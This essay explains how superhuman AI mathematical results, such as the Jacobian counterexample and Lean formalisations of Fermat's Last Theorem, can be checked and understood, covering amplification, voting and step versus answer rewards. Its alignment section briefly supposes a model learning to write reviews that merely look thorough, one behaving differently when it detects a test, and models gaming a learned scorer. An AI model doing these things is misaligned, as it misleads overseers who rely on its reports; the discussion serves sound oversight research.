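# Superhuman performance on complex tasks and whether people can check and understand the results

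## What it means for a result to be superhuman, checkable and understood

Learned computer systems now produce results that no person or team had achieved, most visibly in mathematics. People who could not have found such a result still have to decide whether to believe it, and they usually want to know why it holds. Mathematicians and computer scientists study this problem, as do researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. The first example is a short formula from July 2026, chosen because a reader with school algebra can check the surprising half of it.

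### The Jacobian counterexample

In 1939 the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller asked a question about polynomial maps. A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns another list, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some of these maps can be reversed to recover the original numbers. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) can be reversed by subtracting the square of the first number from the second. Squaring a single number can't be reversed, because 2 and −2 both give 4.

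Keller wanted to know whether a local test is enough to show that a polynomial map is reversible. The test uses the Jacobian determinant, a number computed from the map's slopes at each point. Its size is the factor by which the map stretches or shrinks volume near that point, and where it is zero the map folds or flattens space. For squaring, the determinant is the slope, 2x, which is zero at 0, where the number line folds over on itself. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has no folds, and nearby points always go to different places. The Jacobian conjecture is that every such map is reversible and that its reverse is also a polynomial map.

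The Jacobian conjecture became a famous open problem. Stephen Smale, a Fields Medal winner, put it on a 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026). Mathematicians proved it only in special cases. Wang proved it for maps of degree at most 2, and Moh confirmed it for two variables up to degree 100, as Gao recounts in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026).

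On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and at the AI company Anthropic, posted a map in three variables that breaks it. Alpöge had found the map with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic language model, after Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem. The map turns x, y and z into three new numbers:

P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

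R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 at every point. If the conjecture were true, the map would be reversible, so no two points could land in the same place.

Start with the point (0, 0, −1/4). Since x and y are both zero, every term vanishes except the z in P, and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). Now take (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy = −1/2, and 4 + 3xy = −1/2 as well, while y² = 9/4. Then:

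P = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

Q = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

R = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The output is (−1/4, 0, 0) again. (A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), goes there too.) The map is not reversible.

The determinant takes more work to check. It is easy at the origin, because near that point the map is approximately (z, y, 2x), which has determinant −2. Checking every other point requires expanding a three-by-three determinant of slopes and confirming that all the terms in x, y and z cancel. A computer algebra program does this immediately.

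Nobody found the map for 87 years, and Terence Tao explained part of the reason in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new published two days after the announcement. For a general map of this size, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must all be zero, but the three degree-seven polynomials that make up the map have only 120 adjustable coefficients each. A blind search would almost certainly fail, which is why the map is so surprising when seen only as a formula.

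Readers don't have to take the counterexample on trust. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the whole argument in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs mechanically. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, their library entry dated 20 July, confirms the determinant and the three colliding points, and extends the refutation to every dimension from three upwards. The two-variable case remains open.

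### Certificates

In computer science, a certificate is extra information that makes an answer easy to check. For example, confirming that 8,051 is not prime without any help means trying one divisor after another, but a reader who is told that it equals 83 times 97 can confirm it with a single multiplication. The reader doesn't need to know how the factors were found, or whether the person who supplied them is honest or competent. Alpöge's formula, together with two of the colliding points, is a certificate in the same sense, and whether it works doesn't depend on its having come from a language model.

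One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all maps, but no list of maps that satisfy the claim, however long, could have proved it. Had the conjecture been true, mathematicians would have needed a proof, which is a chain of logical steps leading to the claim, each following from earlier steps or from agreed starting points. A proof is also a kind of certificate, but it may be very long, and checking it means checking every step.

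The same asymmetry exists outside mathematics. A working attack on a computer program is a certificate that the program has a security flaw, but there is usually no such certificate that a program has no flaws. If a reviewer searches for a week and finds nothing, that is some evidence that the program is secure, but the reviewer may have missed a flaw.

### Three properties

The counterexample was better than anything people had produced, easy to check and, at first, mysterious. These are separate properties, and it helps to define a term for each.

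A result is **superhuman** if, by a stated measure, it is better than anything a person or team has produced on the same task. It is **checkable** if a person, program or smaller model that is weaker than its producer can reliably tell whether it is correct with the resources available. It is **comprehensible** if a trained person can understand why it holds, restate it and use its ideas elsewhere.

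A result can have some of these properties without the others. The factors of 8,051 are checkable and comprehensible but not superhuman, since a patient twelve-year-old could find them. A chess tablebase, a computed table of perfect play for endings with few pieces, is superhuman and checkable, but often nobody can explain why the winning move wins. A chess program's record of victories shows that it plays better than any champion, but no champion can confirm that a particular move in a crowded middle game was the best one available.

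"Superhuman" is the word most likely to mislead. It compares a result with the record so far, and doesn't mean that people could never have got there or that a machine worked alone. Alpöge chose the problem and the tool, and has spent a decade using algorithms on questions of this kind. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the Columbia mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that a single counterexample matters much less than a proof of the conjecture would have, and mostly shows that there are a lot of polynomials. That is a fair point about how much mathematics the result contains, but the result is still superhuman in the narrower sense that it settled Keller's question after 87 years of failed human attempts.

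Arno van den Essen had worked on the Jacobian Conjecture since 1985 and could not see how anyone would have come upon Alpöge's map, the counterexample. Van den Essen then rebuilt it with undergraduate algebra in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The derivation starts by guessing that the third component is x + x²y + x³z and that the other two are as simple as possible in z. Van den Essen took the simplest option at each choice and solved for the unknown coefficients, which gave Alpöge's map, apart from a rescaling of the variables. This proves that a person can reach the map by elementary steps. It is weaker evidence that a person would have found it, because the opening guess came from looking at the finished answer. A former student had noticed that the third component of Alpöge's map splits into factors, which no component of a reversible map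 can do. Even with that hint, van den Essen at first assumed that a related and simpler starting polynomial, x + x²y, was too much to hope for, although it also works.

Whether a result is checkable depends on who is checking and what time and tools they have. A person can check the Jacobian map with a pencil, or use a computer to work out the long determinant in a few seconds. Four months later Alpöge released another result found with Claude, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code, too long for anyone to check by hand, but a computer can check it. The day after the release, the people who maintain the checking software vouched for the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Both results are checkable, but in the Riemann case the weaker party that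 does the checking is a program.

### Right answer, right steps, and the reason why

Someone who asks whether a result is "really right" may be asking any of three questions, and an answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to another.

A pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s and gets 1/4. The answer is correct, but the method is invalid, and using it on 26/63 gives 2/3, which is wrong. This doesn't matter to someone who needs only the first fraction, but it does to someone who plans to rely on the pupil for the next hundred. It also matters in a composite task, such as a long proof, where many steps depend on one another and a bad one can spoil the whole.

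A person can check every step of a result without understanding why it is true. Anyone can expand the determinant of Alpöge's map line by line and arrive at −2 with no idea why the terms cancelled. Mathew wanted such an explanation. "One can check out that it's correct," Mathew told Roytburg (2026) for *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, adding that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

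Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gave the same reporter a small example of what such a story does. If he is told that 131 times 137 is four million, he knows without calculating that this is false, because the product of two odd numbers is always odd. The same reason rules out an even answer for any other pair of odd numbers. For Buzzard, understanding something means making it fit in your brain well enough that you could regenerate the result yourself.

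Tao's post supplies a story of this sort for the Jacobian map, starting with the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3). The cubic alone doesn't show which pair it came from, because the linear factor could have been t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3, with the quadratic made of the other two. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same product. But if the linear factor's root is not also a root of the quadratic, a small change to the pair moves the roots only slightly, and it is still clear which root belongs to the linear factor. This kind of multiplication can therefore be reversed locally but not globally, and any counterexample to Keller's conjecture must have the same property.

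The rest of the construction imposes a condition that keeps the roots apart, then cuts down the collection of pairs until what remains is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could verify this last part by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. So understanding comes in degrees, and even a good account of a result can leave part of it not fully explained.

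By the definition above, the counterexample became comprehensible quickly. Tao and van den Essen each restated it in their own terms, and others built on its ideas. A day after the announcement, Gallagher had an infinite family of similar maps in three dimensions. By the end of July, Gao, with Claude Fable assisting in the proofs, had a geometric method that gives new examples in higher dimensions. People have been slower to understand the Riemann proof. Two days after its release, Rubinstein (2026) posted a guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. It was already 265 pages long and rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

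In June 2026 sixteen researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which describes proofs as giving the highest degree of certainty and also imparting understanding. Mathematicians are used to getting both, because when a person writes a proof for other people, readers usually become certain by following the argument. A machine can provide certainty without understanding. Whether that is a loss depends on what the result is for. An engineer who needs a fact can use it without an explanation. But Blumberg complained that "You want to learn something from the answer," and a mathematician who wanted the conjecture settled for that reason has so far received rather little.

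### Language models, provers and verifiers

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Its makers first tune these settings so that the program predicts the next word in enormous amounts of text. This gives it a broad command of language, mathematics and code, but no particular tendency to be correct.

Training by reward comes afterwards. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model's settings to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from a person who reads the attempt, a second model that imitates such a person's judgements, or an automated test. Truth and quality affect training only through the score, so if the scorer cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one that looks good, training will treat both the same way.

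For mathematics an unusually strict mechanical test exists. A proof assistant is software in which people, or models, write both a statement and its proof as code, and a small core program called the kernel checks every inference. Lean is the most prominent one; Isabelle, which Ramos and colleagues used, is another. The factorization from earlier takes one line of Lean:

`example : 83 * 97 = 8051 := rfl`

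Here `rfl` makes Lean compute both sides and check that they are equal. Changing the last digit to 2 produces an error. Serious theorems take far more code. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* reports that an AI system called Gauss helped translate Maryna Viazovska's proofs about the densest packing of spheres into Lean, and that the 24-dimensional case alone took over 200,000 lines. People had already found and understood those proofs, and the translation added a mechanical check.

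All these arrangements have two roles. A stronger party, the prover, offers a result with an argument for it, and a weaker party, the verifier, decides whether to accept it. For the Jacobian map, Alpöge and Claude were the prover, and anyone who worked through the arithmetic above was the verifier. The verifier did not need to trust the prover or be nearly as capable. Much of the research in this area is about the extent to which this can work when there is no short certificate to give the verifier.

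### Why alignment researchers care

Using human judgement to train a system, and then to decide whether to trust it, assumes that people can judge its work. This assumption was safe while models were worse than their users at most things, but it becomes less safe as models improve.

Suppose a company trains a model to review computer code for security flaws, and rewards it when human experts find the review thorough and convincing. The model could learn to find flaws that the experts would have missed, or it could learn to write reports that merely read as thorough. Real reviewing scores higher only where the experts can tell the difference. Elsewhere, both behaviours score the same, and training will tend towards whichever is easier to learn. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the experts would see only reports that seem good. Consumers are in a similar position when they buy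 a portable air conditioner and never notice that it draws warm air into the house.

People often depend on things they cannot check themselves. Airline passengers, for example, can trust a wing they know nothing about because engineers can inspect it and crashes are hard to miss. A track record is good evidence when failures show up promptly, early failures do tolerable harm, and the next case resembles the previous ones. Advice whose results take twenty years to appear does not meet the first condition, and a system that behaves differently when it detects a test does not meet the last.

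This problem is easiest in mathematics, because a proof assistant's kernel can check a proof that no human referee could get through. Most of the work that people would like to hand over to AI systems, such as running a company, choosing a treatment or planning research, has no such checker. We therefore don't know how much carries over from mathematics to that work, and some of the five cases below are more encouraging than others.

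| Result | Superhuman? | Checkable? | Comprehensible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere-packing proofs, rewritten in Lean | No, people proved them first | Yes, by program | Yes, to specialists |
| Jacobian counterexample | Yes | Yes, by hand or by program | Yes, within days |
| Riemann proof in Lean | Yes | Yes, by program only | Not yet |
| A chess program's choice of move in a crowded middle game | Yes, judged by games won | Rarely, for a single move | Sometimes, in hindsight |
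| A model's report that a large program has no security flaws | Unknown without an independent measure | Rarely | The claim is; the grounds for it may not be |

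## How small checkable steps add up to more than a person can do

A reviewer who can't judge a million-line program can usually judge one ten-line function from it. Similarly, nobody can take in the whole of a long proof or a large audit, but a competent person could check any single piece. So a system could perhaps do superhuman work that people can still check if it divided a composite task into steps small enough for a person to judge and took far more steps than anyone has time for. Whether this works depends on how reliable the steps are and who works out what they should be.

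### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into iterated amplification, a training method meant for tasks whose answers people can't grade. A person builds the answer to a hard question from answers to easier ones, and the model learns from the result.

Suppose the judge can add two numbers but can't reliably add more. In the first round, the judge adds pairs, and the trainers teach a model to imitate those answers. The model then becomes the judge's assistant. To total four numbers, the judge splits the list in half, has the assistant total each half, and adds the two results. A second model learns to total four numbers directly, and with its help the judge can total eight. After 20 rounds, the model can total a list of about a million numbers, although the judge has never done more than one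 addition at a time.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a procedure called Amp(M), in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. The trainers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M). The human with M's help is a little stronger than M alone, so M always has something better to imitate, and nobody has to grade an answer to the full question.

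Most questions can be split into smaller ones, though less neatly than a sum can. Someone deciding whether a company should buy a competitor might ask what the competitor earns, what it owes and whether regulators would object. The question about debts would split again, into loans, leases and pending lawsuits. The answers to the smaller questions are then used to answer the larger ones, and at each step a person judges only whether a few answers support one conclusion.

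The post *Humans Consulting HCH* describes what the method would give with perfect imitation and unlimited rounds. A person answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates what that person would say. The imitated person has such a machine too, and so on, forming an endless hierarchy of copies of one person, each with a small question to answer. HCH is a recursive acronym for the post's title, and in the notation above it is a model for which M and Amp(M) are the same. The post offers HCH as the best precise model of a person's "enlightened judgment" but also calls it "a pretty problematic model". Nobody can build HCH, but it is useful as a limiting case because a model that merely approximates it has little hope of answering a question that HCH itself could not.

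Christiano and colleagues tested the method in algorithmic environments, where it learned complex behaviour efficiently without any external reward. The results are encouraging, but algorithmic problems tend to have clean subproblems and exact answers, as the additions do. The results are much weaker evidence about a decision like whether to buy a competitor, where a long argument may be wrong even though no single step looks wrong.

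### How errors accumulate, and how voting removes them

A deep tree has many steps, and each can fail. If a task needs all s steps to be right, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability p^s. When each step is 99% reliable, a task with 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. With 1,000 steps, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000, and with a million steps it is less than 1 in 10^4,000.

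The repair is to ask more than once. At each step, the system collects answers from separate attempts until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes, and then moves on. If there is only one tempting wrong answer, the probability that the right one wins is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Every run of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original run has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it is also the overall odds of the right answer winning. Converting these odds to a probability gives the formula.

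With p = 0.99, each extra vote of required lead makes an error about 99 times rarer:

| Required lead, k | Chance that a given step goes wrong | Chance that a million steps all go right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four takes slightly more than four attempts per step on average, and the lead needed grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

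Voting works best on small steps. If the system voted on blocks of 1,000 steps instead, only about one attempt in 23,000 would produce a block without errors, and nearly all the flawed blocks would differ from one another. The votes would rarely agree, and the whole task would cost roughly 23,000 times as much.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models of the time, working alone, began to fail at around six disks, which takes 63 moves.

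Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system accepted an answer once it led every alternative by three votes. It also discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format, on the theory that a long response about a simple move probably contains faulty reasoning. The system completed all the moves without an error.

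This is good evidence that a weak model can carry out a very long plan. It isn't a superhuman result, since a ten-line program solves the puzzle instantly and a person making one move a second could finish in twelve days. The model was also given the plan in its prompt. Meyerson and colleagues separate execution from insight and say that they tested only execution. In a preliminary extension, agents also proposed ways of splitting a problem and voted on them. The team describes the results on multiplying large numbers as promising.

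#### When errors are not independent

The arithmetic assumes that a second attempt at a step is a fresh chance to get it right, and that all steps are about equally hard. Neither has to be true. A model could be 99% accurate because it is always right on 99 steps out of 100 and always wrong on the other one. On that step, asking it again would produce the same mistake, and every vote would go to the wrong answer.

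If the model is right only 40% of the time on some step, the formula predicts that the right answer will win the vote 16% of the time with a lead of four and 2% of the time with a lead of ten. When accuracy is below one half, voting makes errors more likely. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a long task will succeed, because one step with low enough accuracy can make the whole task fail.

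Meyerson and colleagues tested whether errors were independent. In two separate runs over 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move went wrong both times, as independence would predict. In the full task, though, the first two votes were both wrong on some moves. This happened more often than chance would predict when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers removed many of these double errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting, and a few others were unusually error-prone for no apparent reason.

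They suggest rewording the prompt between attempts or using different models. This should help with quirks of a particular prompt or model, but it won't do much about a misconception that all the models learned from the same textbooks, and a real task may involve several such misconceptions.

### Rewarding steps and rewarding answers

Voting improves the answers of a model that has already been trained. Trainers can also try to improve the steps themselves, using either outcome reward, which scores only the final answer, or process reward, which scores each step. Under outcome reward, the pupil who crossed out the 6s in 16/64 would get full marks, and training would make the trick more common. Process reward would mark that step wrong. It also shows where a mistake occurred, which a wrong final answer after 100 steps does not.

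Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on each reasoning step with feedback on final answers alone in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Both methods were about equally good at producing right answers to school problems, but feedback on final answers alone left more faulty reasoning behind those answers. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained one scorer on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and another on final answers, then had each choose the best of many attempts at a problem. The step scorer's choice was right 78.2% of the time, against 72.4% for the other. They did not use either scorer to train the problem-solving model.

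*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a strong reasoning model mainly on whether its final answers were right, although many people had taken the result to mean that step-by-step scoring was the way forward. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built the model, had tried scoring steps and given up. It found that steps were hard to define and hard to judge correctly in bulk, and that a model in training tends to learn how to get higher scores from a learned scorer without reasoning better.

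Later that year, in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, DeepSeek went back to judging the reasoning. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so the company trained one model to grade written proofs and used that model's grades to reward another. The resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the problems from the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously hard math competition for undergraduates.

Where a reliable answer key exists, rewarding a model only for its final answer seems to take less work and work better than grading its reasoning. It also lets the model discover steps that a human grader would have marked down. Grading the reasoning is worth the extra effort when the argument itself is what people need. A proof assistant largely removes the need to choose between the two methods, because it accepts a proof only if every inference in it is valid.

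### Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest tests so far of dividing up work come from formalisation, the rewriting of a proof as code that a proof assistant can check. In 1995, Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. People expected formalising the proof to take years. For comparison, *Prove2Me* (2026) cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a community of volunteers took about eighteen months to formalise a theorem by Peter Scholze. Kevin Buzzard's Fermat project has funding for five years.

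In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents, copies of a model that work with tools over long periods, formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. In the first attempts, which failed, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively.

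The successful run fixed this with better bookkeeping. It used Prove2Me, a platform from DAPLab at Columbia University. The platform's main idea is a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026). An agent proves one statement from the statements below it, which it may use without having read their proofs. Many agents can then work at once, and none needs to hold the whole argument in memory. The structure closely resembles amplification's tree, except that Lean checks the proofs and nobody trains a new model to imitate the result.

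A tree like this can still contain a false statement. Lean won't accept a proof of it, but an agent can spend days looking for one while others build on the statement as if it were true. So the agents usually reviewed one another's statements before starting on the proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account of the run, reports that on the last morning a reviewing agent approved a false lemma. A second reviewer caught the error by computing a case that the first had only argued about. A review that uses a different method is probably more useful here than asking the first reviewer again, for the same reasons that limit voting.

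People gave the agents little direction. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the project, occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. People wrote no mathematics during the run, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. But the agents took their overall plan from a simplified version of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects.

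Splitting the work also produced a lot of duplication. Claude reported in an assessment about two weeks later that roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and that one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

Neither of Anthropic's accounts lists an error in the published proof, which isn't surprising because mathematicians had already checked it with unusual care. A reviewer found a serious gap in Wiles's first version in 1993, and Wiles needed a year and Taylor's help to close it. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the formalisation, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. The result is superhuman in the narrower sense that no person or team had completed a formal proof of the theorem.

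In November Anthropic repeated the exercise with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. The agents used general tools and a shared database (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). One agent led the other 999 without human direction, and they finished in 30 hours (Imperatrice, 2026, *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*). Much of the gain may have come from using more agents. A thousand agents working for 30 hours put in 30,000 agent-hours, while fifty working around the clock for 11 days would have put in about 13,000. The two runs also used different models and tools, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

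### The finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group is built from finite simple groups, and the classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of them. The original proof that this list is complete runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. These mathematicians were already using a rough form of amplification. Each worked on a part and relied on results that others had stated, and the whole proof was too long for anyone to check alone.

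The arrangement mostly worked. The mathematicians announced the classification as complete in 1983, but a gap remained until a 1,221-page paper filled it in 2004, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report.

In October 2026, Axiom Math released a formalization in Lean of the classification of finite simple groups, 43.1 million lines long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents over 24 days. People seem to have had a larger part in this project than in the Fermat one. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), credits 31 people and displays the initial blueprint given to the agents, which draws on 139 papers and books and contains 108 milestones. Huxiu adds that the work came to about 380 smaller tasks.

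This time the published proof did contain errors. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing hypotheses, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that the project had to resolve. The most serious one concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. Huxiu traces the problem to a proof that Walter published in 1986. Walter's argument required that a particular construction, applied to groups in a certain family, always give another group in that family, but the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. The Axiom team worked with two veterans of the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and got around the problem by proving a new theorem based on Solomon's work from 1976. The classification still holds, although this part of its proof had been faulty for forty years in a literature that specialists knew well.

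A trained person could judge almost any single step in either project, but no one will judge them all. At ten seconds a line, the Fermat code would take about 18 years of full-time reading, and the classification about 60. Spot checks give a fair idea of the average quality of the steps, but a proof needs every step to be right. If one of the 29,500 theorems were fatally wrong, a reader who picked 300 at random would have about a 1% chance of picking it. So in practice, a program does the checking.

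### The Ramanujan objection

In the Hanoi experiment the strategy was in the prompt, and both formalisations began with a proof that people had already found. None of this shows that a tree of small questions could come up with the decisive idea. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point with the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who compiled nearly 3,900 results and often said little about where they came from.

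To dominate a system epistemically, HCH must, roughly speaking, be able to work out anything the system in effect knows. Defenders of amplification want this because a judge who knows less than the system can be fooled by it. The post asks why breaking reasoning into explicit verbal steps should be able to reproduce intuitions like Ramanujan's, when no mathematician since has reasoned as he did.

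The post's main example is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan replied at once with a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he had known the answer was a continued fraction the minute he heard the problem.

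A commenter replied that the leap is not so mysterious, and the steps are indeed short. The numbers to the left of x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to the right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting the two equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 turns this into (2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1, an example of Pell's equation, which every number theorist associates with continued fractions. The solutions for n are 1, 8, 49, 288 and so on, so the street has 288 houses and x is 204. The commenter thinks an experienced mathematician could see the reduction within a minute.

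The same commenter suggests that a more famous feat was less spontaneous than it seems. When G. H. Hardy mentioned that his taxi had the dull number 1729, Ramanujan answered that it is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. According to Bruce Berndt, who spent years proving the results in Ramanujan's notebooks, Ramanujan had written this down long before that conversation.

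These replies weaken the examples more than they weaken the objection. The steps are easy to lay out once someone has said "continued fraction", just as van den Essen could rebuild the Jacobian counterexample with elementary algebra after seeing it. The commenter also attributes the speed to hundreds or thousands of hours spent on one area of mathematics. In HCH, each copy of the person has a small question and limited time, and it isn't obvious that many such copies passing notes could match one person with that much practice.

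Another commenter guesses that HCH would have to take the Ramanujan-like system apart, discover why its methods work, and reason the same way. That may be possible, but the commenter doubts it would be quick. Understanding a tangled computation could take vastly more effort than running it, and perhaps require new mathematical theory. One fallback is for HCH to reject any computation it can't understand within a fixed budget. This is safer, but it would throw out the intuitions that made the system useful.

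The post concedes that explicit steps are good enough for verifying Ramanujan's results, and mathematicians have by now proved nearly all of them. In mathematics, that is most of what a checker needs, because a system can find an answer by any method as long as it then supplies a proof or a certificate. The objection is stronger where the system can't supply either. Suppose a system whose hunches about theorems had nearly always been right, as Ramanujan's were, had a strong hunch about which company to buy. Its record would not show that this hunch was reliable, because people could check the hunches about theorems, and a system that was reliable only when people could check would have the same record.

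## What a proof checker establishes and what it leaves open

People believe the formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups because Lean accepted them, so it matters what Lean checks and what it assumes.

### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a small theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  refine ⟨n, ?_⟩
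  omega
```

The first line, up to `:=`, is the formal statement that for every natural number n, there is a number k such that n + n = 2k. The other two lines are the proof. The second line sets k to n, which leaves n + n = 2n to prove. The third passes this to `omega`, a program that handles routine arithmetic with whole numbers.

`omega` is a tactic, a program that constructs part of a proof. Lean runs the tactics and assembles their output into a proof term, one long expression that contains every elementary inference. The kernel then checks only the proof term, not the tactics, against the statement. If a bug in `omega` produced a faulty inference, the kernel would reject it.

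The check works like type checking in programming. Many programming languages give every expression a type, such as "number" or "text", and their compilers reject a program that divides a number by text. In Lean, a statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying it to a proof of something else is a type error, like dividing a number by text. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, traces type theory to Bertrand Russell, who wanted to rule out paradoxes such as the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. In type theory, an expression like that is a syntax error.

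The proof can be any length and come from any source, including a mathematician, a language model, or a program that found it by trial and error. The kernel applies the same fixed rules to each inference, whereas a human referee gets tired by page 900 and may give a famous author the benefit of the doubt. But the kernel is a very weak verifier in another sense, since it couldn't find a proof of anything interesting.

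Lean can also export a finished proof as a file that contains the definitions, statements and proof terms but no code to run. Other people can then check the file with an independently written kernel.

All this assumes that Lean's logic is consistent. If it weren't, it would contain a valid proof of every statement, true or false. Mathematicians usually take set theory as their foundation, and Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when a slightly extended set theory is. The extension adds infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026), by Mamino and Lorenzo Bresolin, goes further and shows that Lean and the extended set theory prove exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who trusts the extended set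 theory therefore has no separate reason to worry about Lean's logic for such statements.

The logic can be fine even if the program that implements it has a bug or the theorem means something other than its author intended. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly one written by AI. Does the formal statement match the intended one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

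### Does the statement match the intended one?

Buzzard's example is a faulty attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. Lightly rewritten, it reads:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, k > 2 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

In Lean the natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement only has to be well formed to compile, but Lean won't accept any proof of it.

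Somebody trying to prove the theorem would discover this mistake. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. Suppose the author had also required x to be less than 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the statement would be true only because it covers no cases. Lean would accept a very short proof, and a careless reader might report that a computer had verified Fermat's Last Theorem.

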